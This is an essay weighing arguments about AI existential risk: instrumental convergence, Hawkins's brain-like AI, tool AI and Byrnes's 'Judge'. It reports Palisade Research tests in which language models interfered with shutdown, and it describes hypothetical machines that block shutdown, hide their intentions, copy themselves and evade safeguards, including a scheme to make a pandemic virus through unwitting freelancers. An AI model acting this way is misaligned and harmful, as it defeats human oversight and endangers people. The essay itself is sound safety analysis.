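Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, dispute the idea that a rational agent will tend to preserve its goals. Rationality about means requires an agent to take suitable steps towards the goals it has. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it is not failing to take any step the goal requires. A novelist who gives up her goal of writing, for example, is not pursuing that goal badly. Whether she had good reason to give it up is a question about which ends to choose, and instrumental convergence is supposed to concern only means.

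In a LessWrong discussion also titled *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a commenter replied that this is a dispute about words. They were worried about machines that want something the way Gandhi wanted to avoid murder. Such a machine would care about the result itself, whatever we call its attitude.

The philosophers may be right that an agent can give up its goal without being irrational. If so, a rational machine doesn't have to resist new orders, and designers have some hope of building one that accepts them. But the coffee robot chooses while its goal is still coffee. If its designers built it to take whichever action scores highest by that goal, it will block its hearing, whether or not rationality requires it.

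### Tests on language models

Thorstad finds some reassurance in today's language models. Russell imagines a machine told to cure cancer as fast as possible that gives everyone tumours to run more trials. Thorstad put this plan to OpenAI's GPT-4o and got a refusal on the grounds that the aim was to save lives without causing needless harm. He takes this as evidence that an advanced machine would not read its instructions so crudely. The reply is some evidence of understanding, but a model's answer to a hypothetical question is a weak guide to what it would do during a task.

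In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and two colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, tested whether language models would interfere with being shut down. They gave the models a series of simple tasks and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Some models interfered even when instructed not to, and the highest rate was 97% of runs. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined an earlier version of the experiment and suspected that the instructions were ambiguous. The models were supposed to finish the tasks and also allow the shutdown, and it was unclear which took priority. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda stated that the shutdown took priority, the models they tested complied. Schlatter's team also found that the wording of the instructions made a large difference.

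The ambiguity explanation doesn't require a will to survive, which fits Hawkins's view that machines have none. It is less reassuring about premise 3, because a model that puts finishing the task first and treats the shutdown as an obstacle is behaving like the robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee, and people often give ambiguous instructions.

Hawkins, who told Sima that chatbots are not intelligent in the way people are, could dismiss these tests as irrelevant to a machine modelled on the neocortex. He would then have to dismiss the reassuring results too, including GPT-4o's good behaviour in the test involving cancer. Omohundro's 2008 argument for convergence does not depend on language models. It applies to any system that has a goal, can foresee what will happen and chooses its actions accordingly, which would include the machines Hawkins hopes to build.

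## Whether a machine without drives of its own is safe

The coffee robot blocked its hearing because someone had given it a goal. Premise 4 is that designers will choose safe motivations and add safeguards. One defence of this premise is that they should give an intelligent machine almost no goals and keep it from acting on its own. In 2023 the computer scientist Kjell Jørgen Hole, who had earlier written about Hawkins's theory with Subutai Ahmad, developed this defence in more detail than Hawkins had.

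### A neocortex used as a tool

Hole wants to build an artificial neocortex without the parts of the brain that produce emotions. The result would be a tool AI, which answers questions or makes predictions but does not act on goals of its own. Each tool would be an expert in one field, such as medicine or engineering. When it was unsure, it would ask its users what they preferred, and people would check its answers before acting on them.

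He argues that the neocortex would form no goals because emotions arise outside it and it needs them to form goals. For the first claim, he relies on the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who traced seven basic emotions, including fear, rage, care and play, to regions beneath the neocortex that all mammals share. For the second, he cites Antonio Damasio's patients, whose brain damage had drastically reduced their emotions. They could still solve problems, but they made disastrous decisions and often couldn't decide at all.

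Hole admits that this second kind of support is indirect. It also raises a doubt about his tool, because a neocortex that can't choose between options would struggle to decide which line of enquiry to follow. He proposes that users supply the missing preferences, though they might have to answer a great many questions.

Hole accepts that an agent would often make staying switched on a subgoal, and that this subgoal could become permanent. He thinks his tool would avoid this problem because the steps it takes towards an answer would not become lasting subgoals. In Hawkins's theory, thinking is a kind of movement through a learned model, in which the information at one location helps determine where to go next. Hole regards what the tool finds along the way as partial results, not targets it set in advance.

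But even a brief subgoal can cause trouble, since the coffee robot needs to block its hearing only once. Solving a problem also often involves setting targets in advance, as when an engineer decides that a bridge needs another support and then works out where to put it.

The tool still needs some goals. Hole gives it two permanent ones, learning about the world and answering questions, and places them outside the artificial neocortex. To make it curious, designers would add a novelty detector and a way to measure whether it was still learning. They could also set a time limit after which it would stop working on a question. Hole says that these goals create no existential risk because the neocortex generates no subgoals, but that is the point in dispute. Learning about the world is an open-ended goal, and more sensors and computing power would help the tool pursue it.

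The better reason to trust the tool is that people supervise it and decide what to do with its answers. Hole concedes that it might pick up unintended goals from its teachers and that testing might not reveal all of them. He therefore wants experts to keep testing tools already in use, by asking them malicious questions and altering their data. These precautions are sensible, but they would also make a machine with drives safer.

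### Whether people would settle for tools

Steven Byrnes was once enthusiastic about tool AI, but came to think it offered weaker guarantees than he had supposed. He also doubted that people would settle for it. He said that people want robots and would not do without them unless they had rock-solid proof that AI agents would cause a catastrophe.

Byrnes also questioned whether such a tool could be very capable. A system that learns only by prediction might handle an easy question with its first answer, but to solve a hard one it has to learn when to break the problem down and when to abandon a dead end. Prediction alone can't teach it this, because the prediction "I will now think about the left-hand side of the equation" comes true whenever the system acts on it, whether or not the thought is useful. Byrnes thinks people learn good habits of thought because some thoughts are rewarding,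 though he allowed that someone might find a way to manage without rewards. AI companies have since used rewards to train language models to reason at length, which fits his argument. However, a system trained with rewards does not necessarily pursue them afterwards.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, is more hopeful. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world instead of acting in it. One part would generate theories from observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would keep track of their uncertainty. The system could also act as a guardrail by estimating the chance that another AI's proposed action would do harm and blocking the action if that chance was too high. This partly answers Byrnes's point about robots, because people could still use agents while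 a separate system checked them.

Hawkins and Hole expect a machine modeled on the neocortex to be free of goals by design, while Bengio and his colleagues treat that freedom as something engineers must deliberately achieve. Their paper sets out a research plan, and in June 2025 Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to pursue it.

Hawkins wants machines to be more than tools. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that if people wanted to live on Mars, intelligent machines would have to build the habitat first, and he imagined a thousand or ten thousand of them working there. A radio signal can take more than twenty minutes to reach Mars, so people on Earth couldn't approve every step.

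### The Judge

A machine that acts needs some way to tell good plans from bad ones. Byrnes calls the part that does this the Judge, and bases it on Hawkins's story of the hungry animal. The world model proposes a plan and the Judge rates it. If the rating is low, as with the route through the tigers' field, the machine drops the plan and tries another. Byrnes then asks what program the designers should put in the Judge.

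He argues that the Judge shouldn't be a second intelligent machine, because that machine would need a motivation of its own, so he assumes people will write a fairly simple program instead. A reader suggested that the Judge could be a neural network trained to recognise good plans, which would need no motivation. Byrnes agreed this was possible, but he didn't know how anyone would train it.

A simple Judge has to rate plans that it can't understand. Suppose a robot on Mars needs an oxygen machine, which needs a gear, which needs a lubricant, and there isn't any. The Judge must favour promising ideas for finding some, although nothing in its program represents a lubricant. Byrnes's solution is to work backwards:

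1. The Judge starts with a high rating for the pattern of activity in the world model that stands for a finished colony.
2. The world model proposes a plan in which an oxygen machine helps to produce the colony.
3. The Judge stores a high rating for the oxygen-machine pattern as well.
4. The same process passes a high rating on to the gear, and then to the lubricant.

The robot now has subgoals that nobody programmed, which it needs if it is to be any use.

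An essay in the magazine Asterisk describes Byrnes's more developed account of how this works in people, in which parts of the learning system learn to predict how the innate steering system will react. A scientist can therefore feel shame at making a mistake in front of an admired colleague, even though no innate circuit represents colleagues. The essay argues that any brain-like AGI would need at least a simple steering system, but acknowledges that nobody has validated the theory in detail. It also cites a 2023 study that found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. If steering a mouse takes that much machinery, a few lines of code may not be enough to steer a crew of construction machines on Mars.

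Byrnes sees two ways for the Judge to go wrong. One is outer misalignment, in which the Judge's rule does not match what the designers want. His example is the machine that runs a company and whose Judge counts only a higher share price as good. Sensible designers would reject that rule on reflection, but a better one would still be a simple program's approximation of what people want, and a clever machine might find plans that satisfy the approximation without giving people what they want.

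In inner misalignment, the stored ratings do not match the rule. The machine keeps favouring something that the Judge would rate as bad if it had information about the consequences. Byrnes gives Hawkins himself as an example. Hawkins says his motivations come from his old brain, yet his book has a section on how the neocortex can thwart the old brain, and he favours doing so. Byrnes finds it remarkable that Hawkins can plan this and still be baffled that anything might go wrong when engineers give a machine a similar motivation system.

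Hawkins could reply that people have many innate drives, so when he resists one, another may be stronger. A machine with fewer drives might have fewer such conflicts. Still, the human brain is the only working example of the kind of intelligence he wants to build, and people often end up with aims that evolution did not favour.

### Goal-states in Monty

Monty, the Thousand Brains Project's first working system, allows a comparison with an actual design. Clay and colleagues, including Hawkins, use the example of making coffee to explain how such a system could pursue a goal. The goal-states in their example all start from what they call an "innate requirement".

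In *Does Monty Need a Motivation to Drive Model Learning?*, a thread on the project's forum, a newcomer called xiaowenhao asked what would replace the old brain. Niels Leadholm, one of Monty's developers, answered with a version of the coffee example. A module with the goal of reducing the agent's mental fatigue might send the goal-state "brewed coffee is in the machine" to the coffee-machine module, which could then call on other modules. A reply in another thread, *Modelling goal-defined behavior through model-based policy recursion*, mentions modules with knowledge of planning a day, kitchen layouts and power buttons.

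Leadholm said that the top-level goal might come from outside, for example from a human programmer, which agrees with Hawkins about final goals. But a programmer who asks for coffee need not have thought about the power button, because the system derives that step from its world model. The system also sets these goal-states as targets before it reaches them, and Hole says an isolated neocortex does not produce such targets.

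Nothing dangerous follows from the coffee example, since no module in it acts to prevent an interruption, and Monty can't yet make coffee. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025), which Hawkins co-authored, reported the first quantitative tests of Monty, on recognising household objects and working out their orientation. Monty learned models of the objects without rewards, which gives premise 2 modest support. But built-in routines determined how it moved while learning, and the paper left reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards, to future research.

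In a 2025 interview on The Jim Rutt Show, *Jeff Hawkins and Viviane Clay on the Thousand Brains Theory*, Clay said that Monty mostly sensed things and did little to manipulate them. She suggested that an early version might tell an untrained person how to move an ultrasound probe and what the probe was detecting, which would make it roughly the kind of tool Hole has in mind. By April 2026 the Thousand Brains Project had posted talks on ultrasound, scenes with several objects, and connecting Monty to a physics simulator. Monty is still some way from being the machine whose goals Hawkins and Byrnes disagree about.

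### Whether designers can install the goal they mean

Hawkins told Rutt that someone would have to give such a machine its goals and that people must be careful about this. Premise 4 requires the designers to succeed as well as be careful. Today's language models are somewhat encouraging.

In the *new version of intro to brain like agi safety*, Byrnes imagines asking a model to make sure that a file of code has no memory leaks, which occur when a program fails to release memory it no longer needs. Deleting all the code would technically meet the request. The model will usually understand that the user doesn't want this, though Byrnes adds that it might sometimes delete the code anyway.

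Hawkins could say that evidence from language models doesn't apply to a machine built like a brain. Byrnes would agree, but he expects the brain-like machine to be harder to get right. He argues that language models get most of their abilities by imitating people, which may help them interpret instructions with common sense. A brain-like machine would instead look for whatever plans scored well on its reward function, the rule that serves as the Judge.

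The usual way to correct such a machine is to try it out, switch it off if it misbehaves, change the reward function and try again. Byrnes thinks this works well now and will keep working for some time. It fails once the machine can plan around it, just as a person who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch. A machine that foresaw being switched off might hide its intentions until it had copied itself elsewhere. Engineers would probably first see clumsier attempts from less capable machines and could take them as a warning, but they might not stop.

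Testing before release is also limited because a brain-like machine would keep learning afterwards. The Thousand Brains Project's *2026 and Beyond* (2025), a talk by Hawkins, lists continuous learning as one of the project's principles. Byrnes compares designers to parents, who control a child's early surroundings but not what the child learns as an adult after years in a distant city.

Byrnes does not think that disaster is inevitable. The dangerous subgoals come mainly from preferences about the distant future, and designers could try to build a machine without any. He expects that such a machine would achieve little and lose out to less cautious rivals. But people also have preferences about how they act, not just about what results, and human societies still developed science and a global economy. He thinks a brain-like AGI might have a similar mixture of preferences. This is probably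 the most promising version of premise 4, but exactly how to produce that mixture is still an unsolved research problem.

### Automatic brakes

Hawkins's example of a safeguard is a car that brakes when its driver is about to hit something. He told Fridman that how to build such safeguards into an intelligent machine was "a very interesting problem". The brake overrides the driver, but nothing in the car tries to bypass it. A safeguard against a machine's own plans would have to work even when the machine had a reason to bypass it.

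Byrnes considers a module meant to stop a machine from replicating itself by blocking any attempt to copy its source code. If the module is simple, a much more intelligent machine that wants to copy itself will look for a way round it. If the module is intelligent, it needs a safe motivation too. Byrnes would install the simple module anyway, because it could prevent accidents while the machine was still immature. In the long run, he thinks the machine would have to want the safeguard to work, which again requires designers to install the right goal. A machine with that goal might even repair the module when it broke.

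They could also try to build a barrier that no machine could break. Marcus Hutter, an AI theorist, and his colleagues have described one with airtight boxes, Faraday cages to block radio signals, and laser interlocks. Byrnes thinks it could work. It would be better suited to a machine that answers questions than to one that has to build a town.

### Whether a machine could seize enough resources

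In support of premise 5, Hawkins rightly says that no sensible society would let one machine control most of the world's infrastructure. But a program can avoid being switched off by hiding, which requires far less control. In Byrnes's story of the company, the machine secretly copies itself around the internet and earns money to hire freelancers. They receive packages, mix chemicals and mail them on, unaware that they are helping to make a pandemic virus. A rule like the one requiring two people to launch a missile would not prevent this, because each freelancer sees only an odd job.

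A lot has to go right for the machine in this story, and people could notice at any stage. But Hawkins can't easily dismiss the ending, because he told Fridman that many people could soon make a virus capable of wiping out humanity, and that it wouldn't take much money. If so, a machine could do enormous harm without first seizing the world's infrastructure.

A better argument for Hawkins's position is that a machine that killed everyone would soon lose its electricity and spare parts, so it would have a strong reason to keep people alive until other machines could do their work. No machines can yet run the whole chain from mines to power stations and chip factories, and Hawkins doubts that anyone will build a self-replicating factory within a hundred years. But thousands of robots able to build a settlement on Mars without human help would bring machines much closer to surviving without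 people.
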